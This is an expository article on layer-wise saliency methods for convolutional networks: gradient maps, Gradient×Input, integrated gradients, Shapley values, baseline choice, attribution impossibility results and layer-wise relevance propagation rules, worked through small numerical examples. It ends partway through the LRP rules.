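# Layer-wise saliency methods for convolutional networks and their approximation error

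## Convolutional networks and the maps that explain them

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into a short list of numbers, usually one per category, by sliding small filters across it in successive layers. Training sets the values in the filters. A large network has millions of these values, and few have an obvious meaning on their own. A saliency map is a common way to explain a single output of the network. It is a grid of scores in the shape of the image, where each score represents how much one pixel or region mattered to that output. Layer-wise saliency methods compute the grid by passing scores backward from the output through the layers to the image. They need little computation because they reuse the values from one ordinary run of the network, but their scores only approximate what the pixels contributed, and the error varies with the network, the image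 and the method.

### One small image, from pixels to logit

The example network has two layers, a convolution and a head. Its input is a greyscale image of five by five pixels, all black (0) except two in the middle column, which have the values 1 and 3.

The convolutional layer has one filter, a two-by-two grid of weights with −1 in both left-hand cells and +1 in both right-hand cells. Convolution means placing the filter over a patch of the image, multiplying each weight by the pixel beneath it, adding the four products, then moving the filter and repeating. With a stride, or step size, of one pixel, the filter fits in four positions across and four down. The layer adds a bias to every sum. The bias is a constant learned in training, like the weights, and here it is −1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

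The result is a feature map, a four-by-four grid with large values where the image changes from dark to bright, reading left to right. At the right edge of the stroke, where bright changes to dark, the sums are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. Max pooling then divides the feature map into two-by-two blocks and keeps the largest value in each.

```
         image          feature map    after pooling

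row 1    0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0        3 0
row 2    0 0 1 0 0      0 3 0 0        2 0
row 3    0 0 3 0 0      0 2 0 0
row 4    0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
row 5    0 0 0 0 0
```

The head is the part of the network after the last convolution. Here it is a single weighted sum, with weights 2 and −1 for the upper two pooled values, 1 and −1 for the lower two, and a bias of −1. The result, 2×3 + 1×2 − 1 = 7, is the logit, the network's raw score for one class, say "vertical stroke". A network with a thousand classes computes a thousand logits, and a final softmax step converts them into probabilities that add up to one.

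Working networks differ from this one mainly in size. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million photographs. Its first layer slides 96 filters, each seven pixels square, over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels at a stride of two. After ReLU and pooling, 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 remain. The head receives 256 feature maps of six by six, or 9,216 numbers in all. Each position in those late maps therefore corresponds to a large patch of the original image. The patch is still a particular one, because a filter uses the same weights everywhere, so shifting the image shifts the feature map too.

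### The same network, run backward

The calculation so far is the forward pass. The backward pass answers a different question, namely how the logit would change if the pixels changed slightly. The derivative of the logit with respect to a pixel is the rate of that change while every other pixel stays the same. Write $S_c$ for the logit of class $c$, $x$ for the image and $d$ for a small change to it. Then

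$$S_c(x+d) \approx S_c(x) + \sum_i w_i d_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

One backward pass yields the derivative $w_i$ for every pixel at once. It starts at the logit with the value 1 and goes down a layer at a time. At a weighted sum it multiplies by the weight. At a max-pooling step it hands the value to the position that held the maximum and gives the others nothing. At a ReLU it lets the value through if the number that entered the ReLU on the way up was positive, and otherwise sets it to zero. Where several paths meet at one pixel, it adds them. Training relies on the same procedure to adjust the weights; for a saliency map the weights stay fixed and the pass continues down to the pixels. For the small image it gives these derivatives:

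```
0   0   0   0   0
0  -2  +2   0   0
0  -3  +3   0   0
0  -1  +1   0   0
0   0   0   0   0
```

Raising the brightest pixel from 3 to 3.1 raises the logit from 7 to 7.3. The black pixel to its left has a derivative of −3 because brightening it would weaken the edge.

### How a map is drawn

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) made saliency maps directly from these derivatives. It took the absolute value at each pixel and, for colour images, the largest of the three channel values. It used logits because a class's probability can also rise when the logits of the other classes fall. In the small image, this method gives the brightest pixel and its black neighbour the same score, 3. This correctly measures sensitivity, but the map no longer shows that brightening one pixel would raise the class's logit and brightening the other would lower it.

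A saliency map shows these scores as colours. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a common method that scales the scores to the range from 0 to 1, colours them with the "jet" scale (blue through yellow-green to red), and overlays the result on the photograph. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, keeps the sign of the scores instead. Its maps run from −1 to 1 around a fixed zero, with red for evidence for the class and blue for evidence against it.

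Scaling discards the absolute size of the scores, which a reader may want. If every weight in the small network's head were a hundred times smaller, the logit would hardly respond to any pixel, but the scaled map would look exactly the same. A reader comparing two scaled maps therefore cannot tell which image, or which class, had the stronger scores.

Signed scores are also easy to misread after rescaling. If the lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, pixels with no influence fall somewhere in between, at 0.5 for the derivatives above. If the most negative derivative had been −1 instead of −3, they would have fallen at 0.25 and had a different colour. A map is much easier to judge with its original numerical range printed beside it and a note on whether the scores kept their signs.

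The displayed resolution of a saliency map can also be misleading. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) computed maps on a 14 × 14 grid and stretched them smoothly over 224 × 224 pixel images. They note that because each cell covers a 16 × 16 pixel patch, the maps can pick out a hand but not the boundary of a finger.

### What people use the maps for

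In an early use of visualization for debugging, Zeiler and Fergus projected the feature maps of an existing network back into pixels. They saw that the first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between, and that the large stride of four had caused artefacts in the second layer. They reduced the filter width from eleven pixels to seven and the stride from four to two, and classification improved.

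A second use is finding shortcuts, which are cues that correlate with a class in the training images but have nothing to do with the object. Ayyar and colleagues recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, planted a shortcut by adding a white square, five pixels wide, to the top-left corner of every car image in a training set of cats and cars. The network scored 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% on images without it. On the marked images, the peak of the gradient map fell inside the square 96% of the time, and the peak of Grad-CAM, a coarser kind of map, always did. For a network trained without the square, neither peak ever fell there. On clean images, the shortcut network's peaks still fell in the empty corner in 56% of cases for gradient maps and 92% for Grad-CAM, which is consistent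 with its output depending on that corner even when nothing is there. This is a favourable case because Birchfield knew where to look, whereas a person who does not know what the shortcut is has to recognise it from the map alone.

Saliency maps can also locate objects when the network was trained only on image-level labels. Simonyan and colleagues used the highest and lowest scores in each map to seed a colour-based segmentation, drew a box around the result and entered the boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose method was trained on location labels.

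### Two families and a short history

Perturbation methods change part of the input, run the network again and record how the output changes. Layer-wise methods work back from the output through the network's structure, without changing the input. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) made the same distinction under slightly different names in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*.

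The two can disagree even in the small network. Replacing its brightest pixel with 0 and rerunning the forward pass lowers the logit from 7 to −1, a drop of 8. The derivative at that pixel was 3, and multiplying it by the pixel's value of 3 predicts a drop of 9. The results differ because removing the pixel lowers one of the filter's sums to −1, which the ReLU sets to 0, and the derivative at the original image doesn't account for this. For the dimmer pixel, both methods give a drop of 2.

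Both families go back to the end of 2013. In November Zeiler and Fergus published one method of each kind. Their occlusion test slides a grey square across the image and records the probability of the correct class at each position. Their deconvolutional network runs the layers in reverse, putting pooled values back where the maxima were, rectifying them and applying the flipped filters. Simonyan and colleagues followed in December with gradient maps, although others had already used derivatives to explain other kinds of classifier. They also showed that deconvolution and the gradient are the same calculation except at the ReLU, where deconvolution zeroes a value according to its own sign in the backward pass, while the gradient uses the sign of the ReLU's input in the forward pass.

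Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) moved away from derivatives in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Their method divides the output among the units of each layer in turn, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. Positive scores indicate evidence that the class is present, and negative scores indicate evidence against it. They wanted heat maps that an expert could use to check a decision.

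Two further methods date from 2016. *VisualBackProp*, by Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues, describes a way to show in real time what drives a network that steers a car, such as lane markings or other vehicles. The method combines feature maps from all the convolutional layers. Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM, which carries the backward pass only as far as the last convolutional layer and enlarges the coarse result to cover the image. It extended class activation mapping, an earlier technique that worked only for networks with a particular kind of head.

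### Where both are still in use in 2026

Transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another through a mechanism called attention, have replaced convolutional networks in much of computer vision, but convolutional networks are still used where power, memory or data are scarce. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) reports that small convolutional networks dominate on low-power microcontrollers, and that transformers run into memory limits or unsupported operations on older accelerator boards. The applications it lists include robots, factory inspection and farm monitoring. Ahmed and Syfullah's sign-language network is another small convolutional network, with 298,470 parameters, and takes about four milliseconds per image on an ordinary smartphone.

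Medical studies disagree on whether transformers outperform convolutional networks. *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* (2025) cites studies in which transformers do better on various medical imaging benchmarks. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a paper on leukaemia detection, cites others in which fine-tuned convolutional networks do better on small and medium-sized datasets. The amount of data probably explains most of the disagreement, since according to the leukaemia paper, transformers have the advantage where data are plentiful and context matters.

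*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) counts class activation maps, which include Grad-CAM, among the most widely used visual explanations. It identifies 57 papers since 2016 that develop or analyse the technique, excluding the many that only apply it. In a typical application, *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) draws three kinds of activation map for a convolutional network that classifies brain tumours. The highlighted areas broadly match the tumour tissue, which is reassuring but does not establish that the network used that tissue.

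Two recent papers recommend the maps only for quick work. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) values them for rapid inspection because they need only a few backward passes, but favors perturbation for testing what a model relies on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, accepts them for triage, debugging and a first audit, but judges them insufficient on their own to explain what happens inside the network.

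## Deciding what a pixel's contribution means

The brightest pixel in the small network already has scores of 3, 9 and 8. All three are correct, and each is a reasonable measure of how much the pixel matters. A saliency map therefore has an approximation error only relative to a reference quantity, which is the definition of contribution it is meant to match. The same map can be exact for one reference quantity and badly wrong for another.

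### Four reference quantities

Let $f(x)$ be the logit of an image $x$ with $n$ pixels, and let $x'$ be the baseline, an image (often black) that stands for missing information. Let $N$ be the set of all pixels. For any subset $S$ of $N$, let $x_S$ be the image that keeps the pixels in $S$ and takes the rest from the baseline.

Gradient maps use the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which needs no baseline. It measures the rate at which the output changes with the pixel's brightness, so it is not a share of the output.

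The effect of removing a pixel is the drop in the logit when the baseline value replaces that pixel and everything else stays the same:

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x_{N\setminus\{i\}}).$$

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Start from the baseline, insert the real pixels one at a time in random order, and note how far the logit moves when pixel $i$ goes in. The average over all possible orders is

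$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x_S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the pixels in $S$ come before pixel $i$. SHAP, a popular explanation method, estimates the pixel's Shapley value.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, fade the baseline into the image along a straight line and average the derivative on the way:

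$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

With a black baseline, $\alpha=0.5$ is the image at half its brightness. Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete, meaning the scores of all pixels add up to $f(x)-f(x')$.

The derivative takes a single backward pass, while the other three take many runs of the network. Gradient×Input, $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, takes the least computation of any approximation to those three. It assumes that the slope stays constant between the image and black. For a baseline other than black, $x_i-x'_i$ replaces $x_i$.

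For a linear function, several definitions of a pixel's contribution agree. If $f(x)=b+\sum_i w_i x_i$ and the baseline is zero, removing pixel $i$ lowers the output by $w_i x_i$. Inserting it raises the output by the same amount regardless of the order in which pixels are inserted, so $w_i x_i$ is also the Shapley value. The derivative is $w_i$ everywhere between the baseline and the image, so integrated gradients and Gradient×Input also give $w_i x_i$, while the plain derivative gives $w_i$. The constant $b$ is not attributed to any pixel because it remains when the image is black.

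The small network isn't linear, and its two lit pixels get these scores against a black baseline:

| Quantity | Brightest pixel (value 3) | Dimmer pixel (value 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 3 | 2 | |
| Gradient×Input | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Removal | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.5 | 1.5 | 8 |

Turning both pixels black lowers the logit from 7 to −1, a drop of 8. The two pixels' Shapley values add up to 8, and so do their integrated gradients. For the brighter pixel, Gradient×Input is off by 1 if we want the effect of removing the pixel, and by 2.5 if we want its integrated gradients value. For the dimmer pixel, Gradient×Input equals the effect of removal and is twice the Shapley value.

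Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, found a similar split when they trained a network to forecast Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three variables with known equations. From the equations they derived separate references for sensitivity, for methods with a built-in baseline such as Gradient×Input, and for methods with a chosen baseline such as integrated gradients. They concluded that these families measure different things rather than approximating one true explanation. Their references describe the physical system, though, so a mismatch between a method's output and its reference can come from what the network learned as well as from the method.

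Other references exist, such as the measure of flow through the network in the VisualBackProp paper, but most disputes about saliency maps involve these four.

### Thresholds, saturation and interaction

Two functions of two pixels are enough to show where the quantities part. Both pixels have the value 1 and the baseline is zero.

| | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ | $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
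| Output with both pixels | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one pixel | 0 | 1 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Derivative | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient×Input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Removing one pixel | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ outputs 1 when both pixels are 1 and 0 when either is removed. Scoring each pixel by the effect of removing it therefore gives both a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the output. Gradient×Input gives the same scores because it extends the slope at the image, which is 1, down to zero, past the point where the function goes flat. The Shapley value adds the pixels one at a time and averages over the possible orders. The first pixel added changes nothing and the second raises the output by 1, so each pixel scores 0.5. Integrated gradients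 brightens both pixels together from 0. The output stays at 0 until they reach half brightness and then climbs, so the average slope, and each pixel's score, is 0.5.

The function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$ saturates, meaning that it reaches its maximum before the pixels reach full brightness. At the image the function is flat, so the derivative is 0. Removing one pixel also changes nothing, because the other keeps the output at 1. Removing both lowers it by 1. A map of derivatives or of single removals would therefore be blank, although the two pixels are the only evidence. The Shapley calculation and integrated gradients again give each pixel 0.5. In the Shapley calculation, whichever pixel is added first raises the output by 1, and in integrated gradients, the output rises only along the darker half of the line.

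Sundararajan and colleagues used a one-pixel version, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$, to argue against plain gradients. The derivative there is 0, but removing the pixel gives the correct answer of 1. Saturation alone is enough to make the derivative fail, whereas removing a single pixel fails only when a second pixel is redundant with it. Photographs contain many redundant pixels. In Birchfield's shortcut experiment, the white square covered 25 pixels, and blacking out one might have had little effect even if the network relied entirely on the square. Occluding a whole patch reduces this problem if the patch covers all the redundant evidence.

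In both functions, the effect of one pixel depends on the other. Shapley values and integrated gradients split this joint effect evenly, so the scores add up to the correct total but don't show how the pixels interact. The pixels get the same scores whether the network needs both of them or just either one. Removing a single pixel distinguishes these two cases, so switching to a complete method loses information about whether a feature is necessary.

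The two complete methods, integrated gradients and Shapley values, can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$. Along the straight line from zero, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients give it the full output of 1 and give $x_2$ nothing. The Shapley values are ½ and ½, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have been added. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. Their main objections to Shapley values are practical, since pixels can be added in an enormous number of orders and the partly filled images may look like nothing in the training data.

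### What stands for a missing pixel

Changing the baseline changes what the scores mean. If the baseline in the two functions above is 0.5 for each pixel instead of zero, then removal, Shapley values, integrated gradients, and the slope times the change in brightness all give each pixel 0.5 for the threshold function and 0 for the saturating function. The methods now agree because both functions are linear between the new baseline and the image.

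A ReLU network consists of many such unbent pieces. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) define a linear region as all the inputs that can be reached from a given input without the gradient changing. The slope times the change is exact as long as every altered image stays inside the region. Outside it, they note, the error has no general bound, because the gradient in the next region may be quite different. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the network's depth, so the region around a photograph is often tiny, and a black image almost certainly lies outside it. A nearby baseline reduces the error of a map computed from the slope, but the map then describes a smaller change. In the saturating function, zeros are correct if the question is what happens when both pixels go to half brightness.

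Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal. The second condition matters because a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph can bring a class's score to zero, and the attributions may then show traces of that change. For object recognition, they suggest a black image or noise, and note that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

A black baseline also has a drawback, because removal, Shapley values, integrated gradients and Gradient×Input all give a score of zero to a pixel that already equals the baseline, however much the network depends on it. The small network detects a dark-to-bright edge, so the black pixel to the left of the brightest one is half of the evidence there, but all four methods score it zero. Against a uniform baseline of 3, that black pixel gets a removal score of 2, since brightening it to 3 lowers the logit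 from 7 to 5, but the brightest pixel now equals the baseline and its score drops to 0. A zero baseline is also not always black, because many networks receive images with the average training colour subtracted, which makes zero a mid-tone.

Medical images make the choice harder, because black can be a meaningful value in a scan. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes counterfactual baselines, which are images close to the patient's own but without the signs of disease. It proves that the upper bound on the error of integrated gradients falls as the baseline gets closer to the ideal counterfactual. The proof assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, but in a ReLU network it jumps at every border between linear regions, so the result is a sensible guide for these networks but not a guarantee.

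A baseline can also be a set of images. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two ways to fill in missing pixels from such a set. The interventional way uses values from other images regardless of the remaining pixels. The conditional way uses only values that are plausible given those pixels, which requires an estimate of how all the pixels vary together. The two agree in general only if the pixels are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

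Interventional filling is easier and more common, but it makes the scores depend on how the network treats unnatural mixtures. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) give an extreme example in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. Their data lie on a ring in two dimensions, and their function depends on both coordinates. Yet the SHAP value of one coordinate is zero at every point on the ring, because they chose the function's values away from the ring to cancel the effect. They also proved that the zeros are trustworthy if they hold for every shuffled combination of feature values as well as for the real data. This result helps in deciding whether to drop a feature from a model, but not in interpreting one image's saliency map.

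### When the cheap map is exact

For a large class of networks, Gradient×Input equals integrated gradients from a zero baseline. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved this for ReLU networks without biases, and the argument is short. Multiply every pixel by a positive number $\alpha$. Each weighted sum in the first layer grows or shrinks by the same factor. The same ReLUs stay on, max pooling picks the same positions, and the factor passes through to the logit:

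$$f(\alpha x)=\alpha f(x).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ shows that the derivative at the dimmed image $\alpha x$ is the same as at $x$. The quantity inside the integral is then constant, and

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Convolutions, average pooling, skip connections and leaky ReLUs preserve the property. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already established the equality for linear models, but a bias-free ReLU network can be far from linear. According to *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Gradient×Input also gives the same result as the rule-based methods ε-LRP and DeepLIFT when the baseline and all biases are zero.

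A bias breaks the equality because it stays fixed while the image dims. At some brightness it outweighs the weighted sum and a ReLU switches off, as happens halfway along the line in the threshold function. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, describes a ReLU network as a linear function of the input plus a bias term that itself depends on the input:

$$f(x)=\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+b(x).$$

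The sum is the total of the Gradient×Input scores, and $b(x)$ is the part of the output they leave out. In the small network, the scores add up to 11 and the biases contribute −4, giving a logit of 7. In the threshold function, the scores add up to 2 and the bias term is −1. In the saturating function, the scores add up to 0 and the bias term is 1, so the whole output comes from the bias term and the map is empty. Comparing the sum of the scores with the logit is a quick check on any Gradient×Input map, although a match does not prove that the individual scores are right.

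The bias term is large in ordinary image classifiers. Hesse and colleagues compared Gradient×Input with integrated gradients on ImageNet and found a mean absolute relative difference of 79.0% for AlexNet, 97.8% for VGG16 and 93.8% for ResNet-50. When they trained the same networks without biases, the difference fell to 1.2%, 0.4% and 0.0%, and they attributed the rest to numerical error in the integral. Removing the biases lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring classes, by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

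Anyone about to train a network that will need many saliency maps should seriously consider that trade. Deleting the biases from a finished network does not help, because it produces a different network with different outputs. Batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values using training statistics, also adds constants, so it counts as a bias here. A bias-free network outputs zero for every class when given a black image, and Hesse and colleagues advise testing whether a particular application can tolerate the change.

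For bias-free ReLU networks, Gradient×Input is exact only with respect to integrated gradients from zero. For example, the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ equals $x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, which contains no bias. At $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$, Gradient×Input assigns 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$, matching integrated gradients. But removing $x_2$ by setting it to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the map is wrong if the reference quantity is the effect of removal or the Shapley value.

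### What a score cannot reveal

Completeness makes integrated gradients and Shapley values attractive as references, but it limits what a reader can infer from them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024). They consider someone who knows a feature's score and wants to infer how the output responds when that feature changes by at most $\delta$. For example, the person might want to know whether brightening a pixel raises the logit, or whether the pixel has any effect.

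Suppose the person must decide between two behaviours, say rising and falling, and may use any rule for turning scores into verdicts. Specificity is the probability of a correct verdict for the least favourable of the rising models, and sensitivity is the same for the falling ones. For every method that is complete and linear,

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1,$$

and a coin flip already achieves 1. Linear has a narrow meaning here: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

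The theorem assumes that the baseline has some weight outside the range $\pm\delta$, as a black image does for a bright pixel. It also assumes that the class of possible models contains functions that behave in any chosen way inside the range and continue as simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption.

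A model with only one pixel shows why the result holds. Completeness requires the score to equal $f(x)-f(x')$, which depends only on the outputs at two points and does not constrain the slope at the image. With $x'=0$, the function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has a score of 1 and a slope of 0 at $x=2$. A function that rises from 0 to 1.5 and then falls through 1 at $x=2$ has the same score, but brightening the pixel further would lower its output.

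The theorem does not apply to the plain derivative, which is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, over a small enough range, the derivative can identify without error whether the output is sensitive to a feature, and that complete and linear methods cannot. The theorem also does not apply to bias-free networks, because their output must change linearly from a black image to the input, which violates the richness assumption. In these networks, the integrated gradient from zero equals the pixel's value times the derivative, so anyone who knows the pixel's value can recover the derivative.

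Bilodeau and colleagues ruled out a particular inference from attribution scores. Sarpong and Commey overstate this result when they summarise it as a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. Integrated gradients meet the requirements in the theorem.

The guarantee also concerns the worst case, and trained networks might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, moved single features up and down by as much as 10% of their range, and checked whether the scores predicted the network's response. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images. The image tests used small brightness changes to individual pixels, ten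 per test. They are good evidence against reading the sign of one pixel's score as a prediction, but they provide much less evidence about whether a bright region of a map marks something the network relies on.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail, even for very simple functions, if one group of features is correlated, and that scores for groups of features can succeed.

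 That result suits images, where neighbouring pixels rise and fall together and a region is usually what a reader cares about.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, judge the gradient less favorably than Bilodeau and colleagues do. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict at other points more than the prediction alone does. For differentiable functions in general, a gradient is uninformative even if its size is limited, because a function can have any allowed slope at one point and return to its previous values an arbitrarily short distance away. The gradient becomes informative if there is a limit on how fast it can change, or if it is known to be stable around the input. They study tabular data and leave image classification to future work. For a ReLU network, a practical way to show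 this stability would be to measure how far the pixel values can move before the gradient changes, and to report that distance with the saliency map.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses a different problem, ranking strongly correlated features. It gives a computer-checked proof that no such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rank the same features differently. A map of one trained network is therefore weak evidence about another.

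Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then testing it by running the model on altered inputs. If the output's rate of change is limited, the chance of missing a feature that matters shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. In their example of a ten-pixel watermark, detecting whether a 5% change in those pixels moves the output by more than 1% takes roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90% with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

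## Layer-wise relevance propagation and the choice of rule

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) makes a saliency map from one forward pass and one modified backward pass, which carries shares of the logit instead of derivatives. It starts with the whole logit at the output, splits it among the units that feed the output, and repeats the split layer by layer down to the pixels. Bach and colleagues defined the method by what the shares must add up to and left the exact split open. Several formulas for the split, called propagation rules, are now in use, and they can give very different maps of the same network, so a map labelled only "LRP" is hard to judge.

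### The procedure

Let $a_i$ be the value of unit $i$, which in the lowest layer is a pixel. Let $w_{ij}$ be the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $b_j$ the bias of unit $j$. In the forward pass, unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$ to unit $j$, whose weighted sum is

$$z_j=\sum_i z_{ij}+b_j.$$

Let $R_j$ be the score that unit $j$ has received from above. The simplest rule, LRP-0, divides it in proportion to the contributions:

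$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j.$$

The sum over $j$ collects what unit $i$ receives from every unit it feeds. A ReLU needs no separate step. An active unit's score goes directly to the inputs of the weighted sum, while an inactive unit has no score to pass down because its value is zero and it contributed nothing to the layer above. At a max-pooling step, the whole score usually goes to the position that held the maximum.

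In the small network, the logit of 7 is the sum of contributions of 6 and 2 and a bias of −1, so the two pooled values get scores of 6 and 2. Max pooling passes these scores to the feature-map units with values 3 and 2, respectively. The first unit received 1 from the dimmer pixel, 3 from the brightest pixel and −1 from its bias, so its score of 6 splits into 2, 6 and −2. The second received 3 from the brightest pixel and −1 from its bias, so its score of 2 splits into 3 and −1. The brightest pixel gets a total score of 9 and the dimmer one gets 2.

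The pixel scores add up to 11 and the bias scores are −1, −2 and −1, so the total is still 7. This property, called conservation, holds exactly only if the biases count as inputs. Each bias receives the share $b_j/z_j$ of its unit's score, and a map that shows only pixels omits this share. Bach and colleagues mention the alternative of dividing it among the unit's other inputs. The pixel scores then add up to the logit, but they include the biases' contributions.

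Conservation alone is weak evidence that a relevance map is good, as Bach and colleagues point out with a counterexample. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −3 to an output of 2. Splitting the output in proportion to absolute size gives them scores of 1.25 and 0.75. These sum to 2, but the second input gets a positive score even though it lowered the output. Infinitely many other splits also sum to 2.

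### One layer under two rules

The negative weights in the small network all multiply inputs of zero, so they never affect the scores. The following layer has a negative weight on a nonzero input. Its two inputs are 2 and 1, and the logit is the sum of its two units, 3 + 5 = 8.

| | First input (value 2) | Second input (value 1) | Bias | Unit's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × (−2) = −2 | −1 | 3 |
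| Unit B | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 | 5 |

Unit A starts with a score of 3 and unit B with a score of 5. LRP-0 splits unit A's score into 6 for the first input, −2 for the second input and −1 for the bias. It splits unit B's score into 2, 1 and 2 in the same order. The first input therefore gets 6 + 2 = 8, the second gets −2 + 1 = −1, and the biases get −1 + 2 = 1, for a total of 8.

The z+ rule divides a unit's score among its positive contributions only:

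$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+ + b_j^+}\,R_j,$$

where $z^+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise. The only positive contribution to unit A is the 6 from the first input, which takes all 3 points. Unit B has no negative contributions, so its split is the same as before. The first input gets 5, the second gets 1 and the biases hold 2, again 8 in total.

The two rules assign relevance of opposite sign to the second input. This input lowered unit A by 2 and raised unit B by 1. LRP-0 assigns it the net effect of −1, while the z+ rule counts only its positive effect on unit B.

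### Three more rules

LRP-0 has trouble with units whose contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 6 and −5.99, its sum is 0.01, and the two inputs get 600 times and −599 times its score. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the multiples shrink to about 55 and −54. Because ε absorbs part of every score, and proportionally more where the sum is small, it damps units with weak or contradictory evidence. The scores of the pixels and biases therefore no longer add up to the logit. A very large ε absorbs nearly all of the score.

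LRP-γ strengthens positive weights by a factor without discarding the negative ones:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij}+\gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k a_k\,(w_{kj}+\gamma w_{kj}^+)+b_j+\gamma b_j^+}\,R_j.$$

This form assumes that the inputs $a_i$ are non-negative, which holds after a ReLU. It equals LRP-0 at $\gamma=0$ and approaches the z+ rule as $\gamma$ grows.

The αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions as two separate pots:

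$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+}+\beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha+\beta=1.$$

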